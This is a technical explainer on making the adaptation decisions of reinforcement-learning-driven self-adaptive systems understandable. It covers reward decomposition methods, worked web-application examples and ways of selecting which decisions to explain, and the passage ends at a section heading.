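# Explaining the adaptation decisions of self-adaptive systems that learn by online reinforcement learning

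## What is a self-adaptive system that learns, and why are its decisions hard to explain?

A self-adaptive system is software that changes its own structure or behaviour at runtime in response to what it observes. A common example is a cloud service that adds and releases servers as traffic changes. Engineers divide such a system into system logic, which does the ordinary work, such as serving web pages, and adaptation logic, which decides when and how to change the system. Developers can write the adaptation logic by hand as a set of rules, but in a growing body of research it uses reinforcement learning to learn from the results of its earlier changes. What it learns is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, so an engineer who wants to know why it shut down a server at noon can't read the reason there as they could in a handwritten rule.

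### A web application that adjusts itself

Many studies of self-adaptation share one test case, SWIM, which simulates a web application running on a group of servers. Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan's paper *SWIM* gives three reasons for simulating: real web servers are awkward or expensive to deploy, nobody can reproduce their running conditions exactly enough to compare two adaptation methods, and the experiments take a long time. With the adaptation logic built into the simulator, a laptop can simulate 18 hours of traffic on 60 servers, about 29 million requests, in five minutes.

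SWIM's measurements include the request arrival rate, average throughput and average response time. The adaptation logic controls the number of servers and the "dimmer", a number from 0 to 1 that sets the share of requests answered with optional content such as product recommendations.

The goals behind these levers conflict. Optional content brings in more revenue per request but takes computing time, so it slows the site down under heavy traffic. Adding servers restores the speed but costs money, while lowering the dimmer restores it but reduces revenue. The levers also differ in how quickly they take effect. In the SWIM experiments of *POLARIS* (2025), a framework that uses language models to steer adaptation, a new server took 60 seconds to become available, whereas changing the dimmer affects response time immediately.

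*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) lists three reasonable responses to a surge in traffic: pay for more servers, give up revenue by lowering the dimmer, or do nothing and let users wait. The right one depends on how much the owner cares about speed, revenue and cost.

### From written rules to a learned policy

The usual reference model for adaptation logic is a loop called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. In a web application, monitoring collects the request rate and response time, analysis determines whether a change is needed, planning selects the change, and execution carries it out. All four steps use the shared knowledge, which might include response-time limits or a model of how much each server helps. The loop is still widely used. For example, *AI-driven self-healing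 across the edge–cloud continuum* (Bonilla, Diaz-de-Arcaya and colleagues, 2026) uses it to organise a review of 99 studies of software that detects and repairs its own faults.

A hand-written version can be very short. When response time passed 0.75 seconds, one script in the *POLARIS* experiments launched a server if one was available and otherwise lowered the dimmer. It is easy to see why such a script acted, but writing a good one is hard because the developer has to choose the threshold and the remedy before the system runs under real traffic.

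Researchers call this problem design-time uncertainty, and it affects both parts of the adaptation logic. To define *when* the system should adapt, developers would have to anticipate every state of the environment. Feit and colleagues give the example of an application that selects outside services only while running, so nobody knows their quality in advance. To define *how* it should adapt, developers need to know the exact effect of each change. They may know that switching on more features slows the system down, but not by how much. In an industrial survey the paper cites, this uncertainty was one of the difficulties practitioners reported most often.

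With online reinforcement learning, the system learns at runtime whether to adapt and how. It tries changes, measures their effects and adjusts its behaviour. In the MAPE-K loop, monitoring and execution stay the same, but a single action-selection step replaces analysis and planning, and a learned policy replaces the knowledge base. Because "change nothing" is one of the available actions, selecting an action decides both whether to adapt and how.

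This merger makes the system's decisions harder to explain because the merged loop contains no diagnosis. A loop with a separate analysis step can record one, such as "response time above the limit", before it plans a remedy.

### How the policy learns

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines the basic terms of reinforcement learning as follows. At each time step the learner, or agent, observes a *state* s, takes an *action* a, receives a numerical *reward* r and moves to a new state s′. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The agent does not know in advance how its actions change the state, and developers lack the same knowledge under design-time uncertainty. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, where a discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

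In a self-adaptive system, the agent is the adaptation logic and the actions are adaptations. The state comes from monitoring, and developers write a formula that calculates the reward from monitoring data. For SWIM, Feit and colleagues used a weighted sum of user satisfaction, revenue and costs for the reward.

The immediate reward is a poor basis for choosing an action, because a new server costs money now but helps only after it has started. Many algorithms therefore learn an *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the expected cumulative reward if the system takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The *greedy action* is the one with the highest action value in the current state.

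A system that always took the greedy action would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong. Under *epsilon-greedy* selection, the system usually takes the greedy action but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one instead. This exploration can be slow when there are many possible adaptations. *Realizing self-adaptive systems via online reinforcement learning and feature-model-guided exploration* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2022) replaced random trials with trials guided by a model of the system's features, which sped up learning by 33.7% on average across two test systems with many actions. Exploration also makes decisions harder to explain, because some actions are chosen only by chance.

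An invented example shows one step of learning. A web application has three actions: add a server, lower the dimmer, or change nothing. Traffic is heavy and responses are slow. In this state the current action values are 6 for adding a server, 7 for lowering the dimmer and 4 for changing nothing, so the greedy action is to lower the dimmer. This time, however, the random draw falls on adding a server. The application receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state with heavy traffic and fast responses, where the best action has a value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new evidence about adding a server comes to

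target = r + γ × (highest action value in s′) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

The old estimate was 6, and the algorithm moves it a fraction of the way towards the target. This fraction is called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5 (larger than usual, to keep the arithmetic simple), the new estimate is 6 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 8. Adding a server now has a higher estimate than lowering the dimmer, so the greedy action will be different the next time this state occurs. Only a tenth of the target came from a reward that the application actually received, and the rest came from another estimate.

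### Research use and live use

Learning of this kind is common in research, but there is much less evidence of live use. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, call reinforcement learning one of the most widely used machine learning techniques for adaptation, and cite work on data-centre cooling, drone navigation and self-adaptive servers. Their own trial used a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. Feit and colleagues describe their tests as "real-world experiments", meaning that they built a system and ran it under approximately realistic conditions. They used workload traces from real traffic, but ran them on SWIM, a simulated web application.

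*Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (Mayerhoff and Schmidt, 2026) reviews applications in manufacturing, a neighbouring field. Most of the studies it covers validate their policies in synthetic simulations, and only a few connect them to physical testbeds. None of the case studies reported sustained autonomous control of a live production system. Bonilla and colleagues, whose review of self-healing software covers many kinds of AI, also call for empirical work to close the gap between algorithms and industrial application.

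Researchers still use SWIM, but that is little evidence of how widely reinforcement learning has spread. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026) uses it to test a controller that plans with a predictive model, and *POLARIS* relies on language models. Companies may run learning systems without publishing anything about them, but in published work "online" mostly means that the policy learns while a simulated system is running. Opacity may be part of the reason for the reliance on simulation, since Milani and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning agents are often held back from deployment because their behavior is hard to verify and predict.

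### Why the reasons are out of sight

Early work on adaptation by reinforcement learning stored the action values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each action. After the update above, the table for the invented web application might look like this.

| Invented state | Add a server | Lower the dimmer | Change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic, slow responses | 8 | 7 | 4 |
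| Heavy traffic, fast responses | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Light traffic, fast responses | 6 | 8 | 11 |

An engineer can see from these rows that the whole policy is to add a server when responses are slow and otherwise leave the system alone, and that the first decision is close. But a table needs a finite list of states and treats each one separately, so what the system learns at 60 requests per second is not used at 61. SWIM's request rate, throughput and response time all vary continuously, so a table cannot handle them directly.

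Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the measurements as input and outputs estimated action values. The network can handle continuous measurements and generalise between similar states, but what it has learned is spread over its weights, which makes it hard to read. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, illustrate this with a textbook exercise in which an agent must cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The table of values shows clearly that the agent has learned to avoid the edge and reach the goal, which nobody could tell from the weights of a network trained on the same task.

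In the user study, Metzger and colleagues claim that it is impossible to deduce how a realistically complex agent makes decisions from its states, actions and rewards alone. They do not prove this, but the invented application shows why it is plausible. Suppose that, before the update, its log contained the entry "heavy traffic, slow responses; lowered the dimmer; reward 1". That entry could have come from a reward formula that penalizes server use heavily, from one that gives revenue little weight, or from a random trial. In fact, the application lowered its dimmer because it had tried adding servers too rarely and underestimated the result. The log contains the action taken and the reward that followed, but not the values of the rejected alternatives.

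A longer log would help an engineer *predict* the policy's choices. The engineer could even train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the recorded choices. But Milani and colleagues point out that the tree only approximates the policy, so explanations drawn from it describe the tree and not the original policy.

Reading the reward formula is not enough to explain a decision either. The formula may balance several competing goals, and the resulting behaviour depends on how the environment responds over many steps. Even in the readable table, the 8 for adding a server is a single number, so a reader cannot tell how much of it comes from faster responses and how much from revenue or cost.

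### Who needs an explanation, and what counts as one

Developers need explanations for debugging. Online learning spares them from writing adaptation rules, but they still write the reward function by hand, and it has to capture the trade-off the owner wants between goals. Metzger and colleagues write in the user study that this is hard to get right, and that a reward modelled too closely on reality can slow learning, so developers have reason to simplify. When the system then behaves oddly, the cause may be a flawed reward function, which needs to be rewritten, or too little experience, which calls for more training. A developer who cannot tell which it is may well fix the wrong thing.

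Operators have a more urgent decision to make, which is whether to intervene. The invented application might, for example, lower its dimmer during a sale. Overriding that change would slow the site for every customer if the servers are close to overload, but it would be right if the reward function undervalues revenue. Gajcin and colleagues add that legal frameworks such as the EU's data protection regulation may require explanations. They also complain that most existing methods are designed for developers and require considerable technical expertise.

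Authors often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, but Metzger and colleagues separate them in the user study. An *explanation* can be either the process of finding the causes of an outcome and conveying them to someone, or the result of that process. *Explainability* is a model's ability to provide causes for its outcomes. *Interpretability* is a stronger notion, the ease with which a person can understand the model's internal workings. A small decision tree is interpretable, but a collection of several hundred trees is interpretable only in principle, because no reader can keep track of them all.

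Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, also distinguish an explanation, which is made for a particular audience, from passive disclosure of the system's internals, which leaves the user to interpret them. They say explanations have to balance comprehensibility and completeness. A complete explanation would be a full report of the system's behaviour, so any useful explanation leaves things out.

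Leaving things out is harmless as long as what remains is true. An explanation is *faithful* if its statements match what actually produced the decision. In the worked example, the explanation "The application added a server because responses were slow" is easy to believe but false, because a random draw selected that action. After the update, the same explanation is much closer to the truth. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible but invalid explanations may raise trust that has no basis in how the agent decides. They define *fidelity* as how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction. If one checks only the output, fidelity is a weaker test, because a decision tree that imitates the policy can choose the same action for quite different reasons.

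Research on self-adaptive systems has no settled way of testing for any of this. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies related to systems that explain themselves and found mostly concepts, few practical implementations and no standard for evaluation. *Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Straub, Sihler and colleagues, 2026) covered only empirically evaluated approaches. It found few of them, and a mismatch between the studies' stated aims, especially trust and understanding, and their evaluations.

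## How does reward decomposition show what a decision was meant to achieve?

Reward decomposition breaks an action value, such as the 8 for adding a server in the invented web application, into separate parts. Developers split the reward into named channels, and the system learns an action value for each one. An engineer can then see in which channels the chosen action had a higher or lower estimated value than its alternatives, and by how much.

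### One reward, several channels

Many reward formulas are already sums, like the weighted one for SWIM, but a standard learning algorithm receives only the total. With decomposition it receives the separate terms. If R_c(s, a) is the reward in channel c for taking action a in state s, then the total reward is

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

where Σ_c means "add up over all channels". The aim is still the highest total. But each channel now has its own action value, Q_c(s, a), which counts only the rewards in that channel. For any policy π, these values add up in the same way:

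Q^π(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a)

An action value can be split by channel because it is an expected sum over future time steps, and the reward at each step is a sum over channels. The order of addition doesn't matter, so one can total each channel over time and then add the totals.

The identity requires only that every channel value refer to the same policy. If the revenue value refers to one way of running the servers and the cost value to another, their sum is not the action value for either. The first widely noticed method for learning channel values with neural networks violated this condition.

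### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first split rewards to make learning easier. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator summed their action values and picked the action with the highest total. The whole agent reached a globally optimal policy when the subagents learned with Sarsa, an algorithm that updates towards the value of the action actually taken next, but not when they used Q-learning, which updates towards the value of the best next action.

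van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, knowingly gave up optimality for speed. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) is a neural network with a separate output, or head, for each part of the reward. Each head has an easier job than a single output would, because its part of the reward usually depends on only a few features of the state. In one test an agent had to collect five fruits scattered over ten possible places on a grid. HRA had one head for each place and clearly outperformed DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, on an identical network. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man it scored 25,304 points from the usual start and 23,770 from random starts, against human scores of 15,693 and 15,375. It did have help in the form of object positions and other knowledge about the game.

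van Seijen and colleagues were open about the price. They describe the sum that HRA learns as "generally not consistent", meaning that the greedy action under it need not be optimal. Their defence is that two very different sets of action values can lead to the same policy, since only the ranking of the actions matters. That is a fair bargain if the goal is a high score. It is a poor one for explanation, where the values themselves are what the engineer reads.

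Still, their Ms. Pac-Man work gives an early hint of how separate values can help explain an agent's behaviour. One version of the agent improved to about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts far outweighed the values for eating pellets, so the agent had trouble finishing levels. The team found this by analysing the agent's play and then rescaled the heads. A chart of the channel values at those moments would have shown the imbalance directly.

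*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) decomposes rewards in order to explain a program's decisions. It concerns adaptation-based programming, in which a programmer who does not know the best option leaves a choice point in the code and lets reinforcement learning fill it in. Developers of self-adaptive systems use learning because of similar uncertainty at design time. The paper adds a small annotation that labels each reward with a type. In its example, an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning may strike and end the game. The rewards have nine types, eight for the fruit locations and one for lightning. The undivided action values show that moving right is best, but not which fruit the agent is heading for or whether lightning affects the choice.

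They learned the channel values with the Sarsa-style method from 2003. In a follow-up, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, an overlapping team (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) asked whether the available methods learn the right channel values, and concluded that neither HRA nor the Sarsa-style method was satisfactory.

### Three ways to update a channel

Suppose the system takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c in each channel and arrives in state s′. For each channel, the learning algorithm computes

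target_c = r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a′)

and moves Q_c(s, a) part of the way towards it, just as in the single-number update of the previous section. The methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare differ only in which next action a′ they put into this formula.

| Method | Next action used for channel c | What the channel value comes to describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for channel c alone | What the channel could earn if nothing else mattered |
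| drSARSA | The action the system takes next, random trials included | What the channel earns under the exploring policy |
| drQ | The action with the highest total over all channels | What the channel earns under the greedy policy |

The "dr" stands for decomposed reward. The drSARSA rule is Russell and Zimdars's rule with channels in place of subagents, and drQ adapts a 2004 algorithm for teams of cooperating agents.

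A hypothetical step of the web application shows how far the rules can diverge. The application has just received a revenue reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and two actions are available in the next state. In the cost channel, a higher number means less spending.

| Invented next state | Revenue | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add Server | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No Adaptation | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The overall greedy action is No Adaptation, so drQ uses that action's revenue value of 3 and gets a revenue target of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. HRA uses the highest revenue value of any action, which is 5 for adding a server, and gets 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. For costs, HRA uses No Adaptation's value of 4. Its total therefore combines the revenue from adding a server with the savings from not adding one. This in effect values the next state at 5 + 4 = 9, although no action there is worth more than 7.

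With drSARSA, the target depends on chance. It is 3.7 when the application takes the greedy action and 5.5 when it randomly tries Add Server. If it tries Add Server one time in ten, the target averages 3.88.

Juozapaitis and colleagues object to drSARSA because engineers normally switch exploration off after training, which leaves them with values for a policy that no longer runs. Making exploration very rare doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs good values for the rejected actions, and the system only learns those by trying them. The objection is weaker for a self-adaptive system that keeps exploring in live operation, because the exploring policy is the one that runs. Their more basic objection is to HRA, which generally overestimates the action values. Its greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training, and its channel values do not describe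 what that policy will do.

### What the theorem covers

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the values drQ learns for each combination of state, action and channel converge, with probability 1, to the correct channel values of the optimal policy. As is usual for Q-learning, the proof requires that the system update every combination of state and action infinitely often and that the learning rates shrink, but not too fast (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite).

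The drQ targets summed over all channels equal the ordinary Q-learning target, so the existing convergence proofs apply to the total. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual channels. Standard proofs rely on a contraction, meaning that every update shrinks the distance to the correct values by at least a fixed proportion. A drQ channel does not appear to have this property early in learning, because a small change in another channel can alter which action has the highest total and make this channel's target jump. The drQ proof shows that the contraction does hold after a finite number of updates and leads to the correct values.

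The theorem holds only for action values stored in a table. For larger problems, the same paper introduces drDQN, which applies the drQ rule to neural networks but isn't covered by the proof. It has one set of outputs per channel and picks the next action with the highest sum across channels. Since a table can't hold SWIM's continuous measurements, the guarantee doesn't extend to the kind of system an operator would want explained, and the accuracy of its channel values has to be checked by experiment.

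### A check against exact values

Juozapaitis and colleagues ran such a check in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the correct values. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for a gold bar, 1 for one treasure and 15 for another. It also has to avoid a monster. Cliffs, the monster and treasures end the episode, but gold does not. The reward channels are cliff, gold, monster and treasure. The best policy is to walk around the cliffs to the larger treasure.

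During training, the team repeatedly computed the exact channel values of each agent's current greedy policy from the known rules of the grid, and measured the average distance between these and the learned values. The distance fell almost to zero for drDQN and the neural-network version of drSARSA, and both agents learned the optimal route. It stayed large for HRA, which failed the task.

In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. The channel values showed why. For moving up, which collects the treasure and ends the episode, HRA predicted only a treasure reward. For each of the other three moves, it predicted a similar treasure reward plus a gold reward. The gold channel had learned its values as if the agent would next make the best moves for gold, and the treasure channel as if it would make the best moves for treasure.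 With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the treasure by one step reduces its value by only 1%, so the predicted gold reward easily made the other moves look better than moving up. The agent faced the same comparison at every step, so it collected neither reward.

This is good evidence against HRA as a basis for explanation, because its charts would have shown an engineer gold that the agent was never going to collect. It is weaker evidence for drDQN, because the networks in Cliffworld had no hidden layer and their input was a list with a 1 for the agent's cell and a 0 for every other. Such a network stores a separate number for each cell and action, so it is effectively a table, as van Seijen and colleagues remark about the same arrangement in their fruit experiment. The near-zero error therefore confirms the theorem in the setting where it already applies. The test also gives little support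 to the complaint about drSARSA, because its values were practically the same as drDQN's.

### Comparing two actions

Accurate channel values still have to become something that a person can read. Erwig and colleagues proposed comparing two actions at a time. Their *reward difference explanation* (RDX) subtracts the channel values of one action from those of the other:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

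A positive difference favors a₁ and a negative one favors a₂. A bar chart usually shows these differences, with one bar for each channel.

The example is again the invented web application, in a new state and with slightly different actions. It can change nothing (No Adaptation), add a server or remove one. Higher values are better in every column, including the costs column.

| Invented values | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Total |
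|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Adaptation | 10.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| Add Server | 9.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 16.8 |
| Remove Server | 8.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 15.0 |

The greedy action is No Adaptation. It differs from Add Server by +0.7 for satisfaction, −1.0 for revenue and +0.5 for costs. Users are happier and spending is lower, but revenue is also lower, so the net advantage is only 0.2. No Adaptation differs from Remove Server by +2.0, +0.5 and −0.5 on the same three rewards, so the only advantage of removing a server is that it saves money.

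The channels show an engineer that adding a server matters a good deal, even though the two totals, 17.0 and 16.8, are nearly equal. The two actions have quite different effects that happen to cancel out, and a modest error in any one estimate could reverse the choice. The +0.7 for satisfaction is also surprising, since one would expect an extra server to please users. Perhaps pages slow down for a while when traffic moves to a new machine, or perhaps the application has tried adding servers too rarely to have a good estimate.

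A full chart is easy to read with three channels, but some reward functions have many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward combines over ten types. To shorten such charts, Erwig and colleagues defined the *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. (Their printed formula compares the sum of the advantages with a negative number, so even an empty set would qualify. They evidently mean the number's absolute value, which the 2019 paper uses.) To find the set, one adds advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds the total disadvantage, d.

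For No Adaptation compared with Add Server, d is 1.0. The advantage in satisfaction is only 0.7, but adding the 0.5 advantage in costs gives 1.2, which exceeds d. The explanation therefore needs both satisfaction and costs. For No Adaptation compared with Remove Server, d is 0.5, so satisfaction alone is enough.

Juozapaitis and colleagues renamed this set MSX⁺ and added a second set, MSX⁻, to show why all the advantages in MSX⁺ are necessary. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose combined size is greater than v, the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. In the comparison with Add Server, v is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the revenue disadvantage of 1.0 exceeds it, so MSX⁻ contains revenue. In text, the whole explanation might read: "The application did not add a server, because better satisfaction and lower costs together outweigh the lost revenue, and neither would have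 done so alone."

In this case the minimal explanation includes all three channels, so it is no shorter than the full one. Minimal explanations are more useful when there are many channels and a few dominate. In the fruit example, three fruits with a combined advantage of 0.22 were enough to justify moving right rather than up, against disadvantages of 0.20. One fruit, with an advantage of 0.14, was enough to justify moving right rather than left, against disadvantages of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, Erwig and colleagues found that a single channel was sufficient in the vast majority of cases. That result comes from one small grid in which most channels represent a fruit in a particular place. Explanations for a web application with three broad, conflicting goals can leave out less.

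The explanations are also short because each compares only two actions. Khan, Poupart and Black defined a minimal sufficient explanation in 2009 that had to prove the chosen action better than every alternative at once. It could become long when the alternatives were worse for unrelated reasons, and it needed a perfect model of the environment. However, an engineer may have to read several pairwise explanations to understand a single decision.

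### Debugging a lunar lander

To see how engineers might use these charts, Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents on Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent fires a rocket's engines to land it safely. They split the reward into eight channels. Four come from the task: a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, and separate penalties for the fuel used by the main and side engines. The other four are shaping rewards, which developers add to guide learning. They depend on the rocket's angle, speed and distance from the landing pad, and on whether its legs touch the ground. The networks had a hidden layer, unlike the earlier ones, which were equivalent to tables. The agents trained with drDQN and drSARSA learned to land consistently.

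The charts showed that these successful agents chose their actions based almost entirely on the shaping rewards. Even close to the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted of the rewards for speed and distance from the pad. This matters if the agent is meant to land safely, because the shaping rewards are only a stand-in for that goal. Relying on them isn't necessarily a fault, since some kinds of shaping reward provably leave the optimal policy unchanged, and an agent that slows down near the pad to earn a speed reward is also avoiding a crash.

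The HRA agent, by contrast, learned to crash. Its chart showed that doing nothing scored better on fuel, speed and stability than firing an engine. Each penalty channel had learned separately that ending the flight quickly kept its penalty lowest.

HRA's charts also showed large positive values for some channels that could only subtract points, such as the speed penalty, which should be impossible. The team traced this to Adam, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which could produce small positive values early in training. The error then grew because each target builds on earlier estimates. A total that mixes gains and losses could easily have hidden it. A self-adaptive system can be checked in the same way without an exact solution, because a positive value in a cost channel that can only be zero or negative means that something is wrong with the learning.

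These findings are persuasive as demonstrations of debugging, but they come from researchers examining their own agents in states they picked. Lunar Lander also had no exact values to compare with. The paper says its tool is meant for experts first and leaves non-expert users to a separate study.

### The split is a choice

van Seijen and colleagues point out that one can decompose a reward function in infinitely many ways. They wanted a split that makes learning easy, with each part depending on few features of the state. For explanation the parts also have to mean something to the reader, and the choice between reasonable splits can change the explanation of the very same decision.

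In the invented example, suppose the developers had merged revenue and costs into one channel called profit. No Adaptation would then have a profit value of 7.0 and Add Server 7.5. The totals would still be 17.0 and 16.8, so the decision would not change. But the differences would now be +0.7 for satisfaction and −0.5 for profit, and the minimal explanation would shrink to satisfaction alone. From this, an operator would learn that the decision favored user satisfaction over profit. With separate channels, the operator learned that satisfaction justified the decision only in combination with lower costs. Both explanations are correct, but they might well lead to different discussions about whether to change the reward function.

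The channel values also depend on the weights in the reward formula. If revenue counted for more than 1.2 times its present weight, its disadvantage would exceed 1.2 and Add Server would have the higher total value. This calculation is a rough guide to how close the decision was. It is exact only if all later decisions stay the same, and a system retrained with the new weight would probably change those too.

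However the reward is split, the channels describe only expected results. They show that No Adaptation had a lower expected cost, but not which measurement, such as a falling request rate, produced that estimate.

### Work since 2025

The core of the method has hardly changed. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of a field that also uses reinforcement learning to control live equipment, still presents the vector of rewards and drQ as the way to explain decisions by reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) describes the two explanation types in their 2019 form. It also lists several projects that combine reward decomposition with other methods, including the work of Feit and colleagues. Newer research mostly extends what the channels can show and makes them easier to obtain.

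A channel value combines expected rewards from the next second to the distant future, so it does not show when the system expects each gain or loss. To show this timing, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, train a model to predict the expected outcome at each future time step separately. The outcome can be a reward or an event, such as a breached response-time limit. Their method can also predict outcomes for actions the policy would not choose, so actions can be compared as in a reward difference explanation. They describe the approach as independent of splitting by channel, so one could combine the two to show, for instance, that the revenue advantage of Add Server only appears after ten minutes.

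With drQ, developers have to expose the reward channels before training begins. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead decomposes the reward for a controller that has already finished training. The controller in the paper learns its policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. A language model reads the code of the reward function, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the function so that it returns them separately. The system then simulates the future from the current state and adds up each part of the reward over time. Other language-model components check the code, help to repair errors and describe the resulting charts in words.

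The test case was a set of four connected water tanks, where two pumps must keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. Water for one tank affects the other, so the two goals compete. In one example, the decomposed reward showed that the controller first concentrated on the level of the second tank and only later reduced the error in both. The evidence for such explanations is limited so far. The reported accuracy of about 97% measures how often the language model picked the right explanation tool for 90 sample questions. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations themselves only qualitatively, on selected examples, and did not test them with users.

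Simulated channel values also differ slightly in meaning from learned ones, because they show what is likely to happen rather than what the system estimated when it chose. In drQ, the learned channel values add up to the numbers that determine the greedy action, so an engineer who reads them sees the estimates behind the choice, including any mistakes. Suppose the invented application leaves its servers unchanged because it wrongly estimates that a new one would bring little revenue. The learned channel values would show that low estimate. An accurate simulation would show Add Server earning more, which would alert the engineer to the bad decision without revealing the estimate that caused it.

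## How are the decisions worth explaining selected?

Reward decomposition can explain any single decision, but a running system makes too many for an engineer to review. If the invented web application decides once a minute whether to adapt, it makes 1,440 decisions a day, and an engineer spending half a minute on each chart would need twelve hours to read them all. Most charts would show the application leaving its servers alone for the same reasons as a minute earlier. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, warn that people who review long records may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss important states. A program therefore has to select a few decisions to show, and its selection rule affects what the engineer believes about the rest.

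### Signs that a moment deserves attention

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for moments worth explaining in data that a learning agent already has or can easily collect. The agent counts how often it visits each state, n(s), how often it takes each action there, n(s, a), and how often that action leads to each next state, n(s, a, s′). Dividing n(s, a, s′) by n(s, a) gives an estimated probability for each transition. The agent also has its action values and a state value V(s), the highest action value in state s. Some analyses also need records such as the average reward for each action and the average error in predicting its value.

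From these data the framework computes *interestingness elements*, signs that a moment in the agent's history deserves attention. It works at three levels.

| Level | What it analyses | Examples of elements |
|---|---|---|
| 0: task | Rewards and transitions | Unusually high or low rewards; actions with unpredictable results |
| 1: interaction | The agent's behaviour and what it has learned | Frequent and infrequent states; certain and uncertain choices; large prediction errors |
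| 2: meta-analysis | Combinations of the other data | Local minima and maxima of state value; likely paths from a minimum to a maximum |

A *reward outlier* is a state and action whose average reward, R̂(s, a), lies far from the overall average r̄:

|R̂(s, a) − r̄| > λ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and λ is a threshold the developer picks. If the web application's rewards averaged 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a λ of 2 would select decisions with rewards below 1.0 or above 3.0. An outage would probably qualify, but adding a server just before a surge might not, because the immediate reward is ordinary and the benefit comes later.

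*Execution certainty* measures how consistently the agent acts in a state. If p(a) is the share of visits on which it took action a, and N is the number of actions, the evenness of its choices is

ξ(s) = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

Evenness is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all actions equally often. Suppose that each time the web application was in a certain state, it changed nothing 90% of the time, added a server 5% of the time and removed one 5% of the time. The evenness for that state is 0.36. In another state the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%, so the evenness is 0.78, and the framework would list the state as uncertain. The agent may need more training or an operator's advice for such states.

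How much the evenness of action choices reveals depends on how the system explores. Sequeira and Gervasio's agents favoured actions with higher values while they learned, so close values produced mixed choices. An epsilon-greedy system that has finished learning takes its greedy action with the same probability in every state, whether that action's value exceeds the next highest by 0.2 or by 20. Evenness is then the same in every state, and any differences in the counts come from changes in the greedy action during learning. Sequeira and Gervasio want to keep that history because it shows which situations were hard to learn, but they add that one could compute evenness from the policy or the action values instead.

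A state s is a *local minimum* if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every next state s′ that the agent has observed after s, and a *local maximum* if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for all of them. In the three-state table near the start of this report, the highest action values were 8 for heavy traffic with slow responses, 10 for heavy traffic with fast responses and 11 for light traffic. If the application can get from each state to the others, heavy traffic with slow responses is a local minimum and light traffic is a local maximum. Minima show how the agent acts in states it estimates to be bad. The framework can also search for the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows how the agent usually recovers.

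Another element, called contradiction, finds states where the actions' values do not match their immediate rewards. Adding a server would often qualify, since it costs money at first and brings benefits later. An onlooker might well question such a decision.

All these definitions depend on the agent revisiting states. With measurements as fine-grained as SWIM's, almost every state is new, so most counts would be 1 and most states would have only one observed successor. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that neural networks could estimate the missing quantities. XRL-DINE, the technique in the next section, uses modified versions of some elements.

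### What viewers concluded from different selections

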